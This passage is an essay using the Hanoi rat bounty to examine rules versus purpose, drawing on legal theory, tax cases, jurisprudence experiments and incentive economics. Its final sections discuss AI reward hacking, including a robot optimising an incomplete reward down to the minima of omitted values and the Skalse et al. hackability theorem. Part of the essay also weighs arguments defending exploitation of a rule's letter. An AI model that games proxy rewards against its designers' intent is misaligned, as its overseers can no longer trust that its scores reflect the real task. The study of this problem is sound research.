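Schauer reports that Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose, and not just language, to identify its clear cases. This makes the dispute narrower than people usually remember. Fuller held that consulting the purpose is part of what makes something law, while Hart came to see it as optional for a legal system. Schauer argues for sometimes refusing to consult the purpose and accepting the bad result, so that every judge, official or policeman can't rewrite the rules according to what he thinks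 best, since he may be mistaken.

This argument is a serious one in the case of bounties. Someone deciding whether to spend the night catching rats in a sewer needs to know that the tails will earn money in the morning. If the clerk can refuse tails because he suspects that they don't serve the bounty's purpose, honest catchers risk being refused along with the rat farmers. Officials falsified records in India's snake and wildlife bounties, and wider discretion would have made that easier.

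### Deciding beforehand or afterwards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. In his terms, the content of a rule is set before people act, while the content of a *standard* is set afterwards, when an official or a court judges what they did. A numerical speed limit is a rule. Montana for a time used a standard, requiring drivers to be "reasonable and prudent", until a court struck it down in 1998.

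Under either a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out what good driving is. The designer of a rule does this once, in advance, while a standard leaves every driver to guess and every judge to decide, so the work is repeated each time. Rules therefore tend to take less work when the behaviour is common and much the same each time, and standards when it is rare and varied. Hanoi's bounty was an extreme case of common, uniform behaviour. On its busiest day the city recorded more than 20,000 rats. If officials had spent one minute asking where each rat had come from, they would have needed 333 hours, or about 33 people working ten-hour days, to decide on payments of one cent each.

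Kaplow also insists that timing and detail are separate, since a rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple. Saying the Hanoi offer was too crude is therefore different from saying the city fixed it too early. A somewhat more detailed offer, still fixed in advance, might have paid only for whole corpses or only for rats from the sewers.

Kaplow and Hart disagree about what the designer lacks. In Kaplow's analysis, the designer lacks information about the rule's right content, which can be gathered now or later with different amounts of effort. In Hart's, no amount of effort beforehand would supply all of that content, because part of it does not exist until somebody makes a choice about the toy car.

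Economists have a related idea, the *incomplete contract*, which does not specify what the parties must do in every situation that matters to them. A contract may be incomplete because it costs too much to think of every remote possibility and write it down, or because both parties can observe something that neither could prove to a court. An inspector in a village outside Hanoi might be certain that he was looking at a rat farm and still be unable to show which of that morning's tails had come from it. Neither Aristotle nor Hart offers this third explanation of the gap, which can arise even when the inspector has both foresight and a clear aim.

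In the 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (not the Hart of the park example) argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open about its use. Under the bounty, almost all such decisions fell to the catchers. They chose where a rat came from, how it had lived and what became of it afterwards, and the city could do little except stop buying. The city had more control when it sent crews into the sewers, because it decided where they hunted. The workers still had the right to refuse, and Vann says they went on strike.

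### Is an intent a list or an ability?

People sometimes say that no rule captures an intent because an intent is "holistic." That could mean that an intent is a list of conditions, complete in principle but far too long to write out. It could also mean that an intent is an ability to judge new cases, which no list would reproduce.

The exploits in Hanoi support the view that a purpose can be written down as a list of conditions. Each exploit broke a condition that can be stated in a few words, and that condition fully explains what went wrong. If the officials had added a condition whenever they discovered a new trick, they would presumably have found fewer new tricks each year.

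Another, more general argument starts from a remark by John and colleagues that anything that can make decisions is physical and therefore finite. An official judges new cases with a finite brain, so some finite description of that brain, however enormous, would give the same verdicts. Anyone who thinks an official can reach verdicts that no possible list could capture has to explain where those verdicts come from.

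The case for an ability becomes clearer if we test the sentence that seemed to sum up what the city wanted, "a cent for every rat by which a person reduces the number in Hanoi". Under it, a resident who burned down an infested house would have earned a good deal. The officials would not have wanted that, but adding "without burning houses" would have misstated their view, because after the rat hunt failed they themselves burned the belongings of plague victims and often their homes. They objected to residents burning houses on their own initiative to kill some rats, and their view would have changed with the severity of the outbreak, the risk to the neighbours and perhaps who owned the house. Each of these considerations affects how much the others matter, so a list of separate conditions, which a case either meets or fails, is the wrong way to write them down.

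Hart's chapter gives another reason. Any condition we add is made of general words, and so are any instructions for interpreting it. Even a word as plain as "wild" becomes unclear when a family leaves out rice for the rats behind its house and kills a few every week. We can define "wild", but somebody will then have to interpret the definition.

The finite-brain argument still holds, but it proves less than the designer needs. A complete description of an official's brain would not be a list of conditions about rats, and no clerk could use it. It would also reproduce whatever the official says when he is tired or badly informed. The ability view is the better guide for anyone writing an offer or a prompt for an AI system, because at some point the writer has to rely on the reader's judgement. Adding conditions still helps, as the list view implies. Excluding farmed rats would have improved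 the rule even though nobody can define "farmed" perfectly.

### Did the officials intend anything about cases they never imagined?

Either view could be correct only where there is an answer to find. Even if no official in Hanoi had thought about rat farms before the city discovered one, it would be strange to conclude that they had no intent about farms until then. Farms cost the city money, did nothing to reduce the number of wild rats and may have added to it. Everything the officials wanted counted against paying for them, so the answer was settled before anyone considered the question. For cases like this, Hart overstates the point when he writes that an inability to anticipate brings with it an indeterminacy of aim. The toy car is different because people want both a quiet park and happy children, and there the two conflict.

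The case of the people who hatched wild snakes' eggs for Bombay's reward is more like that of the toy car. The government wanted fewer people to die of snakebite, and it did not want to waste money. The naturalist H. M. Phipson favoured the practice, but a treasury official could have objected to the cost. Better information about how many young cobras survive would have narrowed the disagreement, but someone would still have had to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Until someone did, the government probably had no intention either way about paying for hatchlings.

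Aristotle's test gives no firm answer here either, because what the legislator would have said depends on whether he had last spoken to Phipson or to the treasury.

Fuller could avoid this difficulty because, as Schauer explains, he meant by "purpose" what a reasonable person might see a reasonable law as serving, not what the lawmakers had in mind. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) likewise notes that, for Fuller, working out a rule's purpose means judging what it *should* be. This produces answers in cases the lawmakers never considered, but reasonable people may still give different ones. Hart took the aim of the park rule to be peace and quiet, while the 2020 paper describes it as safety. A fast, silent electric car would be acceptable on Hart's account but not on the paper's.

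The purpose Fuller would look for in a rule can also differ from what the rule's designer wanted. A reasonable plague policy for Hanoi would have given full weight to the Old Quarter, where most people lived, but the French officials may have cared more about the French Quarter. If so, a catcher who worked only in the Old Quarter served the purpose Fuller would look for better than he served what the officials paying him wanted.

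So far this section has treated the officials as if they all wanted the same thing. John and colleagues acknowledge that a society's goals cannot always be put into a consistent order, and an invented example shows how that could happen inside a city hall. Three officials have to choose between paying for rat corpses, paying for rat tails and paying nothing. The health officer wants proof that the rats are dead but would accept any bounty over none, so he ranks the options corpses, tails, nothing. The treasurer would rather save the money and expects tails to attract the most claims, so he ranks them nothing, corpses, tails. The building manager cares mainly about the smell, so he ranks them tails, nothing, corpses.

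Two of the three officials prefer corpses to tails, two prefer tails to nothing, and two prefer nothing to corpses. Each official's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever policy the city adopts, two of the three officials would have preferred the same alternative. If a clerk asks what the city intended, the answer will depend on which two options he asks about.

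## Is it wrong to exploit the letter of a rule?

We can safely assume that none of Hanoi's officials wanted the bounty to pay for farmed rats, and that the farmers knew this. Some people would call the farmers cheats for that reason. Others would say that the city owed them the cent per tail it had offered, and had only itself to blame. Both sides can agree that it is wrong to lie to collect a reward. To keep fraud out of the argument, suppose that the offer promised a cent for any rat's tail and said nothing else.

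### Two arguments about one bargain

The argument in the agent's defence runs as follows.

1. An offer asks for what its stated conditions describe, and for nothing more.
2. The designer alone chose those conditions.
3. An agent who honestly meets them has delivered what the designer asked for.
4. Nobody does wrong by delivering what a buyer asked for, so if the result is bad, the fault is the designer's.

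The contractors in Texarkana who taught children the answers to the test made much the same defense. The opposing argument is that the agent acted in bad faith.

1. When the purpose of an offer is obvious, both sides understand the offer in the light of it.
2. The agent knows that the designer would refuse to pay if he could see what was going on.
3. Taking the money anyway exploits the designer's trust, much as a lie would.
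4. It is wrong to exploit someone's trust in this way, even if every word the agent says is true.

American contract law contains a version of this second argument. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, holds that every contract imposes a duty of good faith on both parties, and it lists "evasion of the spirit of the bargain" as one kind of bad faith.

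The defence is weakest in its last step, because someone else may have a complaint even if the buyer has none. The chemical plants that made extra HFC-23 gave the buyers of carbon credits the permission to emit that they had paid for. But the harm fell on everyone who lives with the climate, and none of them had agreed to the terms.

The accusation of bad faith has a different problem, which is that it would also cover behaviour most people accept. A supermarket sells milk below cost to attract people who will then buy other things. A shopper who knows this and buys only the milk defeats the purpose of the offer, and the supermarket loses money on her, but hardly anyone would call her dishonest. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the agent has taken on the designer's purpose or owes the designer some help with it. An employee has usually done so by accepting the job. The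 pupil who skims twenty thin books has perhaps done so in a milder sense, since the head teacher is paying her to do something for her own good. A stranger who answers a public offer of cash for tails looks more like the shopper. One difference is that the supermarket expects some shoppers of this kind and allows for them in its prices, whereas Hanoi's officials had not allowed for rat farms.

### How people judge a breach of the letter or the spirit

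The accusation also depends on whether people consider a rule's purpose part of the rule. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with prohibitions rather than rewards.

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, ran five small online studies. In one, 81 people imagined driving at either 57 or 87 miles per hour where the limit was 55. Three-quarters of those driving at 57 accepted that they had broken the law, but none thought they should get a ticket. Of those driving at 87 miles per hour, 88 per cent thought they should. In another study, 61 people looked at a photograph of a car parked across a painted line. When the car stuck out towards a wall, 52 per cent thought it deserved a ticket, compared with 97 per cent when it took up part of the next space.

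In the study closest to gaming, 60 participants imagined parking in a disabled space at a university where any car with a disabled person's licence plate could use one. Half imagined that they had the plate but no disability, so they obeyed the letter of the law but not its spirit. Of these 30, 24 thought they had violated the law's intention, but only 10 thought they should get a ticket. The other 30 imagined that they were disabled but had borrowed a friend's car without the plate, and 17 of them thought they should get a ticket.

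Garcia and colleagues conclude that people assign blame mainly for violating the spirit of a law. Their speeding and double-parking results support this, but in the disabled-parking study people were, if anything, more willing to punish a driver who had broken only the letter. Seven of the 30 people with the plate wrongly thought they had parked illegally, so as few as three may have wanted to punish conduct they recognised as legal.

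*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* tested the same contrast with four rules. One was a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wants clean floors. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the text of the rule, while a barefoot guest with muddy feet defeats only its purpose. The 200 volunteers were much more likely to say someone had violated a rule when he had broken its text. *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in a preregistered experiment. Its 119 participants each made 96 quick decisions about eight rules, and the results were almost the same.

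| Study | Question | Yes, if only the letter was broken | Yes, if only the spirit was broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia and colleagues, disabled parking | Should you get a ticket? | 57% | 33% |
| *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* | Did the person violate the rule? | 62% | 22% |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Did the person violate the rule? | 65% | 26% |

The answers also depend on what else the researchers ask. In the last experiment of the 2020 paper, 364 people rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When the researchers asked only about the rule, or about the rule and its wording, breaking the text and defeating the purpose received nearly equal ratings, 3.46 and 3.54 out of 7. When they also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the rating for breaking the text rose to 4.58, while the rating for defeating the purpose barely changed, at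 3.45. The paper's explanation is that people who can express blame separately treat "did he break the rule?" as a narrower question. If so, many people who say that a gamer kept to the rule may still think badly of him. But Engelmann and colleagues found a large gap without asking about blame, perhaps because each participant saw all the kinds of case side by side.

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, tested in 15 countries whether people apply a rule by its text or its purpose, with 5,794 participants across all their studies. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the cases, a law meant to prevent accidents that punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks only the text, while one who has taken ecstasy defeats only the purpose.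 People generally gave more weight to the text, though how much more varied markedly between countries, and legal experts relied on it more than laypeople did. People also followed the literal meaning more closely when they played a game that rewarded them for giving the same answer as a partner they could not talk to.

If these results carry over to rewards, most people would say that a rat farmer kept to the terms of the bounty, and a sizeable minority would say that he broke them. That would be some evidence against the claim that both sides of a bargain understand it in light of its purpose. It would not show that the farmer behaved well, because most of these studies asked only whether someone had broken a rule, and people can be wrong about whether someone behaved well.

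### What tax law does about it

Courts cannot leave this question open, because they have to decide who owes what. They have had the most practice in tax cases, since taxpayers have a strong motive to satisfy the words of a statute while defeating its purpose.

A famous American case began in 1928, when Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell 1,000 shares that a company she owned held in another firm, and keep the money. If her company had simply given her the shares, they would have counted as a dividend, and she would have owed income tax on their full value of about $133,000. But the law let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined broadly enough to include moving assets into a new company with the same owner. On 18 September she set up a new company. Three days later the old company transferred the 1,000 shares to it. On 24 September she dissolved the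 new company, received the shares as its remaining assets, and sold them. She reported a capital gain of only about $76,000, which was taxed at a lower rate.

Each step of Gregory's transaction fitted the statute's definition of a reorganization. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and said that her wish to do so was irrelevant. It ruled against her because the new company had existed for only six days and done no business, so the transaction was not the kind of reorganization the statute covered. She had to pay tax as though she had received a dividend.

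The court denied Gregory the benefit because her transaction was not what the benefit was for, without needing to decide whether she had acted in bad faith. Similarly, a city could have good reason to refuse to pay a bounty for the tail of a farmed rat, because paying it does not rid the city of a rat, even if the farmer has done nothing to be ashamed of.

Later rules go further. Under a 2010 American statute, a transaction to which this doctrine applies must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A taxpayer who fails this test owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if he did not disclose the relevant facts, even if he acted in good faith. Under Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013, courts must consider, among other things, whether a taxpayer intended "to exploit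 any shortcomings" in the tax provisions, which is close to a legal definition of gaming.

### The objection from legal certainty

Taxpayers, like rat catchers, need to know in advance how an official will apply the rules to them. British judges gave this argument great weight in a case against the Duke of Westminster, reported in 1936. The Duke could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct yearly payments that a formal deed bound him to make. So he promised the gardener payments of this kind, on the understanding that the gardener would keep working and not claim his full wages as well. The House of Lords let him keep the deduction. Lord Tomlin said that every man is entitled, if he can, to arrange his affairs so that he owes less tax.

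Certainty also helps people who disagree live under the same law. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* points out that legislators who disagree about aims can still vote for an agreed text, and that a clear text lets people with different moral outlooks plan their lives around it. An official who enforces the purpose of such a law may be enforcing an aim that never had majority support. The coordination game fits this argument, since the players relied on the literal meaning when they had to agree without talking.

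For contrived schemes the objection seems fairly weak. Someone who sets up a company in order to dissolve it six days later should expect a court to ask about its purpose. The British rule applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must prove that a scheme meets this test. The objection is much stronger against penalties, because they punish a person for misjudging where the limit lay, while the loss of a tax advantage need not treat him as a wrongdoer. It also has some force in Hanoi, where a family that had bought cages and feed because of a public offer would lose that money if the city stopped buying farmed rats without notice.

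### Did Hanoi's residents owe the French anything?

Taxpayers in a democracy have some say in the rules and some share in what the money buys, but the Vietnamese residents of Hanoi had little control even over the planning of their city, including the new sewers where the rats bred. Vann told Saigoneer that the rat hunt is "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", and that he enjoys laughing at a colonial state that historians usually present as a horrible machine. His sympathy for the residents is understandable given the later plague measures. The authorities burned Vietnamese houses but spared French ones, and they seized bodies, which left the families with no proper way to venerate their ancestors.

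This reading shows who won, but not what the rat farmers intended. Some may have meant to defy the French and others may simply have wanted the money, but no farmer's own account has been found.

The social psychologist Fernández-Dols takes a more radical view in a commentary printed with the article by John and colleagues. He sees counting dead rats not as a faulty proxy but as one of a set of exploitative practices by which the French tried to build an ideal new France in Asia, and he thinks it failed because that goal was impossible. In his view, the residents gamed the count less out of amoral self-interest than as "a way of making everyone happy" under demands that nobody could meet. In support, he cites his own experiment, in which people could misreport a coin toss to earn undeserved money. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear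 and the procedure was fair.

In their reply, John and colleagues accept that those in power often use proxies to make their position look legitimate, and that recreating France in Vietnam was a goal worth abandoning. But they think Fernández-Dols goes "decidedly too far" when he blames goals in general instead of proxies. If a goal is worth having, an imperfect proxy can still help people approach it, and the task is to improve the proxy.

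Both sides have a point about Hanoi, because the French had more than one goal. Killing rats was possible, even if building a new Paris in the tropics may not have been, and a tail was poor evidence of a dead rat whatever the campaign's wider purpose. The gaming also did not make everyone happy, since Vann describes the officials as furious. Fernández-Dols is more persuasive about why people felt free to exploit the offer. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, which draws on a survey of 260 parents about 425 children, suggests that people look for loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. Colonial subjects fit that description at least as well as children do.

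People's judgements also seem to depend on whether they approve of a rule's purpose. *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,473 participants. Moral views of the purpose helped to explain why people departed from the literal reading, especially when they had to answer quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) reports that morally good purposes influence such judgements far more than bad ones. Someone who thinks of the bounty as plague control may therefore condemn the rat farmers, while someone who thinks of it as part of a colonial project may say the French should honour the rule as they wrote it.

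The farmers neither shared the officials' intent nor accepted French rule, so that intent alone probably gave them no duty to look beyond the words of the offer. They may still have owed the officials honesty, because nobody had to sell tails, and a person can owe honesty to a trading partner whose government he rejects. A Vietnamese horse dealer who told a French officer that a lame horse was sound would still be lying. But this duty rules out only fraud. Condemning the farmers for gaming the offer would also require showing that they had taken on the officials' purpose, and selling tails to a government they had no part in choosing doesn't show that.

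The farmers may still have owed something to their neighbours. Fewer rats meant less risk of plague, and the people of the Old Quarter had as much reason to want that as the French did. They had no more say than the farmers in how the city went about it. For them, the exploits differed a good deal. Someone who brought live rats into Hanoi exposed residents to more fleas. Someone who kept and killed rats in a village outside the city cost the government money but did the neighbours little harm, as long as no rats escaped. The colonial government also raised much of its revenue from the Vietnamese, through taxes and through monopolies on salt, alcohol and opium, so some of the money lost was theirs.

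## What can be proved about rewards that only approximate a goal?

The officials in Hanoi could have asked beforehand whether paying a cent per tail was likely to help. Economists and computer scientists have since proved theorems about rewards that only approximate what a designer wants. Four of these theorems apply fairly directly to bounties, but each rests on assumptions that people often leave out when they cite it.

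### Paying for one task when another matters too

Few home renovation contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, even though builders often finish late, which can be miserable for the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that this is because such a bonus could lead builders to neglect other things the owner wants but cannot measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail. They saw the same problem in paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, since teachers might then neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

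In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the renovation, the builder divides his effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. He cares only about his total effort, and is happy to do a certain amount without a bonus. The job is worthless to the owner if the builder completely neglects the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the owner should then pay a fixed wage. Even a tiny bonus would make the builder put all his effort into the measured task, whereas on a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides it, so he will do as the owner asks.

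He switches so abruptly because he finds the two tasks equally tiring and can swap one for the other freely. In their more general model, a bonus can be worthwhile. If the measure is exact and the agent does some of each task, the best rate of pay is

*v* − *k* × *w*

where *v* is what one more unit of the measured task is worth to the designer, *w* is what one more unit of the unmeasured task is worth, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best rate is closer to zero.

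Suppose residents of Hanoi can either catch rats or block the holes through which rats reach people's food, and the city can count rat tails but not blocked holes. A dead rat and a blocked hole are each worth one cent to the city. If catching one more rat takes time in which a resident would have blocked half a hole, the best bounty per tail is 1 − ½ × 1 = ½ cent. If the resident would have blocked a whole hole in that time, the best bounty is zero. Catching rats may also make blocking holes easier. For example, someone who has opened a drain to catch rats might find it easy to block the drain afterwards. If each extra rat caught leads to half an extra hole blocked, the best bounty rises to 1½ cents.

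This argument against bounties works only if people would do the unmeasured job without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume this about teachers, who have other reasons to teach well. The assumption is much less natural for strangers selling tails to the city, who may have been doing nothing about rats before the offer. It suits employees better, including Hanoi's sewer crews, whom the city could have told to block holes as well as hunt. But even the crews went on strike, which fits poorly with the model's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

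Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The city could have paid some people per rat and employed others, at a fixed wage, to block holes. That would have protected the work on the holes, but it would not have stopped people from cutting off tails and letting the rats go, because those tails looked the same as tails from dead rats.

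### Three ways to produce a tail

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its *risk*, which is how much it varies for reasons outside the agent's control, and its *distortion*, which is how much it encourages the wrong mix of actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an earlier model of Baker's in which distortion makes weaker incentives preferable even without any risk.

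Distortion is easiest to see with an invented example, in which a person can obtain a tail in three ways.

| Action | Effect on the goal | Tails delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill a wild rat | 1 | 1 |
| Cut off its tail and release it | 0 | 1 |
| Rear a rat | −1 | 1 |

Rearing scores −1, assuming each reared rat ends up loose in the city. Amounts are in thousands of rats, and a reduction of one thousand is worth 1 to the city. Doing an amount *x* of any action costs the person *x*²/2, so each additional rat takes slightly more effort than the last. Someone who earns *b* per unit will continue with each action until the next unit costs *b*, at *x* = *b*.

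The bounty therefore leads people to do *b* of each action. The reared rats cancel out the killed rats, so the city gets no reduction, while people have spent 3*b*²/2 on the work. The *surplus*, meaning the value of the reduction minus the cost of the effort, is −3*b*²/2. This is negative for any positive bounty, so the best bounty is zero.

Now suppose that rearing costs twice as much, or *x*². People then rear half as many rats as they kill. The reduction is *b* − *b*/2 = *b*/2 and the effort costs 5*b*²/4, so the surplus is *b*/2 − 5*b*²/4. This is greatest when *b* = 0.2, where it equals 0.05. If the city could pay only for killing wild rats, it would offer 1, people would kill one unit, and the surplus would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, ten times what paying for tails achieves.

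In this example, any bounty above 0.4 gives a negative surplus. If the city pays 1, the full value of a dead rat, the surplus is −0.75, so everyone taken together would have been better off without a bounty.

Even at the best rate, none of the surplus goes to the city. It pays people 0.1 for 0.5 units of tails, which is what the reduction is worth. An employer can recover such a payment by offering a lower fixed wage, but a city that buys tails from the public has no wage to lower. If the city considered only its own budget, it would offer 0.1 per unit and gain 0.025.

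The example also shows which change to the token would have helped most. With the cost of rearing still doubled, the best bounty for each kind of token is as follows.

| What the city pays for | Best bounty | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tail from any rat | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The whole corpse of any rat | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| A tail from a wild rat | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The whole corpse of a wild rat | 1.00 | 0.50 |

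Paying for corpses again instead of tails helps little while the farms remain. Excluding farmed rats from the bounty helps far more, even if people can still cut the tails off wild rats and release them. This ranking depends on farmed rats ending up loose. If farmers kill every rat they rear, farming scores 0 instead of −1, and the best bounty on tails is positive even when all three actions cost the same.

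When all the actions cost the same, a designer can check a token by multiplying each action's effect on the goal by the number of tokens it yields, then adding up the results. If the total is zero or less, no positive bounty can help. For tails, the total is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, showed that costs complicate this check, because the best measure leans towards tasks that the agent finds easy rather than weighting tasks exactly as the designer values them. In the Hanoi example, the tail had the same weights before and after rearing became more expensive, and only the change in cost made it worth paying for.

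### When the reward leaves something out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that specifying a reward for an AI system is closely related to the economists' problem of paying a worker whose actions the employer cannot fully observe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a version of this problem in which a person values several things and gives a robot a reward based on only some of them.

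In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, more of anything the person values is better, but resources are limited, and each thing has a minimum level. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its reward. They proved that if the world settles into a final state, everything the reward omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could take a little from something omitted and use the resources to increase something the reward includes.

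The claim that optimising an incomplete reward can do unlimited harm comes from their stronger theorem, which needs two conditions. The first concerns the states of the world that resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that are worth at least some given amount to the person. However low that amount is, these states must form a closed and bounded region (a *compact* set). Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always either exceeds the available resources or becomes very bad for the person. The second condition is that something the reward omits must be able to fall low enough. Then, for any level of wellbeing, however low, there is a floor low enough that the robot will eventually take the person below that level. But for any particular set of floors, the possible loss is finite.

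In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth tests these conditions with a small example. Someone values happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and measures the value of the world as *x* + *y*. Resources allow any combination for which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. The reward depends only on happiness, so the optimiser ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

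The floor on beauty matters a great deal here. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would push it all the way down, because its reward doesn't include beauty and the freed resources would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. It would give up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, leaving the world with a value of about −5.7.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for explaining when proxies fail. It is too weak because the example satisfies it even when optimisation helps, as when the world begins with 2 of each and its value rises from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. That would probably exclude the Hanoi case, since even the worst plague could kill only a limited number of people.

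He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one thing the proxy omits is above its floor. When this holds, maximising the proxy cannot produce a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted thing is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that thing at its floor is worse than the present. When this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. A world with 3 each of happiness and beauty meets Actual Balance, but a world with 2 of each does not.

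Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. Once we know that optimisation drives everything the rule omits to its lowest level, and that this would be worse than the present, very little remains to be proved. The advantage of Actual Balance is that a designer can try to check it by asking what the rule leaves out and whether losing all of that would outweigh any gain.

Hanoi's bounty did not necessarily make rat control worse. If people devoted all their effort to producing tails, and farms produced the most, nobody would hunt wild rats. But if nobody had hunted them before the bounty either, the city would have lost no rat control unless rats escaped from the farms. Losses are more certain in other things that a cent per tail doesn't account for, such as the city's money and the time people could have spent on other work.

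Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot also needs no rest or pay to keep optimising. A rat catcher stops when the next tail would cost him more than a cent to get, and all the catchers stop when the city runs out of money or cancels the offer. A city that pays a small bounty from a fixed budget may therefore never get near the state the theorem describes.

The same model gives some more hopeful results. A reward that omits some of what the person values is safe if the robot can leave those things exactly as they are and the reward reflects the person's true values for everything else. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can reward whatever matters most at the moment, let the robot make small changes, and then choose a new reward. Neth objects that this requires measuring everything of value, when people usually use a proxy because they can't. He suggests a more modest policy of stopping whenever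 things seem to be getting worse. That requires knowing only whether things are improving or getting worse, but Hanoi couldn't tell even that because it had no count of living rats.

### What "hackable" means

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a computer program that learns from rewards could improve its score on a proxy while doing worse at the real task. They call a complete way of behaving a *policy*. It sets how likely the program is to take each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies such that switching from one to the other increases one reward and reduces the other. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

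*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

The first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable as long as its only choice for each room is whether to clean it. If it earns 1 only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

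The exception disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the reward for the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets an average reward of 0.5 and is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises to 1 while its worth to the owner falls to 1.

The main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If the set of policies contains an *open set*, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies is open if any small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. A reward is *trivial* if every policy in the set earns the same expected total, and two rewards are *equivalent*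 if they rank all the policies in the same order.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose that a goal and a proxy agree about the best and worst behaviour, and rescale both so that the best scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Some other behaviour scores 0.7 on the goal and 0.4 on the proxy. Now let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start, so that it follows the best behaviour with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise. On average this scores 0.55 on both. Switching to the coin raises the proxy score from 0.4 to 0.55 and lowers the goal score from 0.7 to 0.55. To rule out every such reversal, each behaviour must score the same on both scales, and then the two rank everything identically. (This version needs an agent that can toss a coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues use a geometrical proof for agents that choose afresh at every step.)

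Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. But if the agent is restricted to finitely many policies, and at least two of them differ in how often they lead to particular actions in particular states, then every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it. The robot that either cleans a room or doesn't is an example.

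Later papers often drop these qualifications. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, write that a proxy is unhackable if and only if one of the two rewards is constant, and that exploits therefore exist for any non-trivial proxy. This leaves out finite sets of policies and equivalent rewards, which are unhackable without being constant. If a city values each dead rat at one cent and pays two cents for each, its reward is twice the true value and ranks all behaviour the same way. The abstract by Skalse and colleagues makes the second omission easy to repeat, because it doesn't mention equivalent rewards either.

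For a bounty, the theorem means that a designer cannot expect to rule out every reversal with a rule that is only nearly right. People can divide their time in endlessly many ways, so the exception for finite sets is of little use unless the designer can restrict what they do. But a hackable bounty may still work well. If a resident of Hanoi could have discovered a cure for plague instead of collecting tails, he would have delivered fewer tails and done much more good. That possibility is enough to make the bounty hackable, even though nobody collecting tails was likely to face that choice. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

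An unhackable reward can also be useless. Suppose each person in Hanoi could deliver only one tail, whether by killing a rat, cutting off its tail or rearing one. All three actions would earn a cent, so the reward would be trivial for these actions and therefore unhackable, but it would give nobody a reason to choose killing over the other two. If people could instead earn two cents by rearing two rats, the reward would become hackable.

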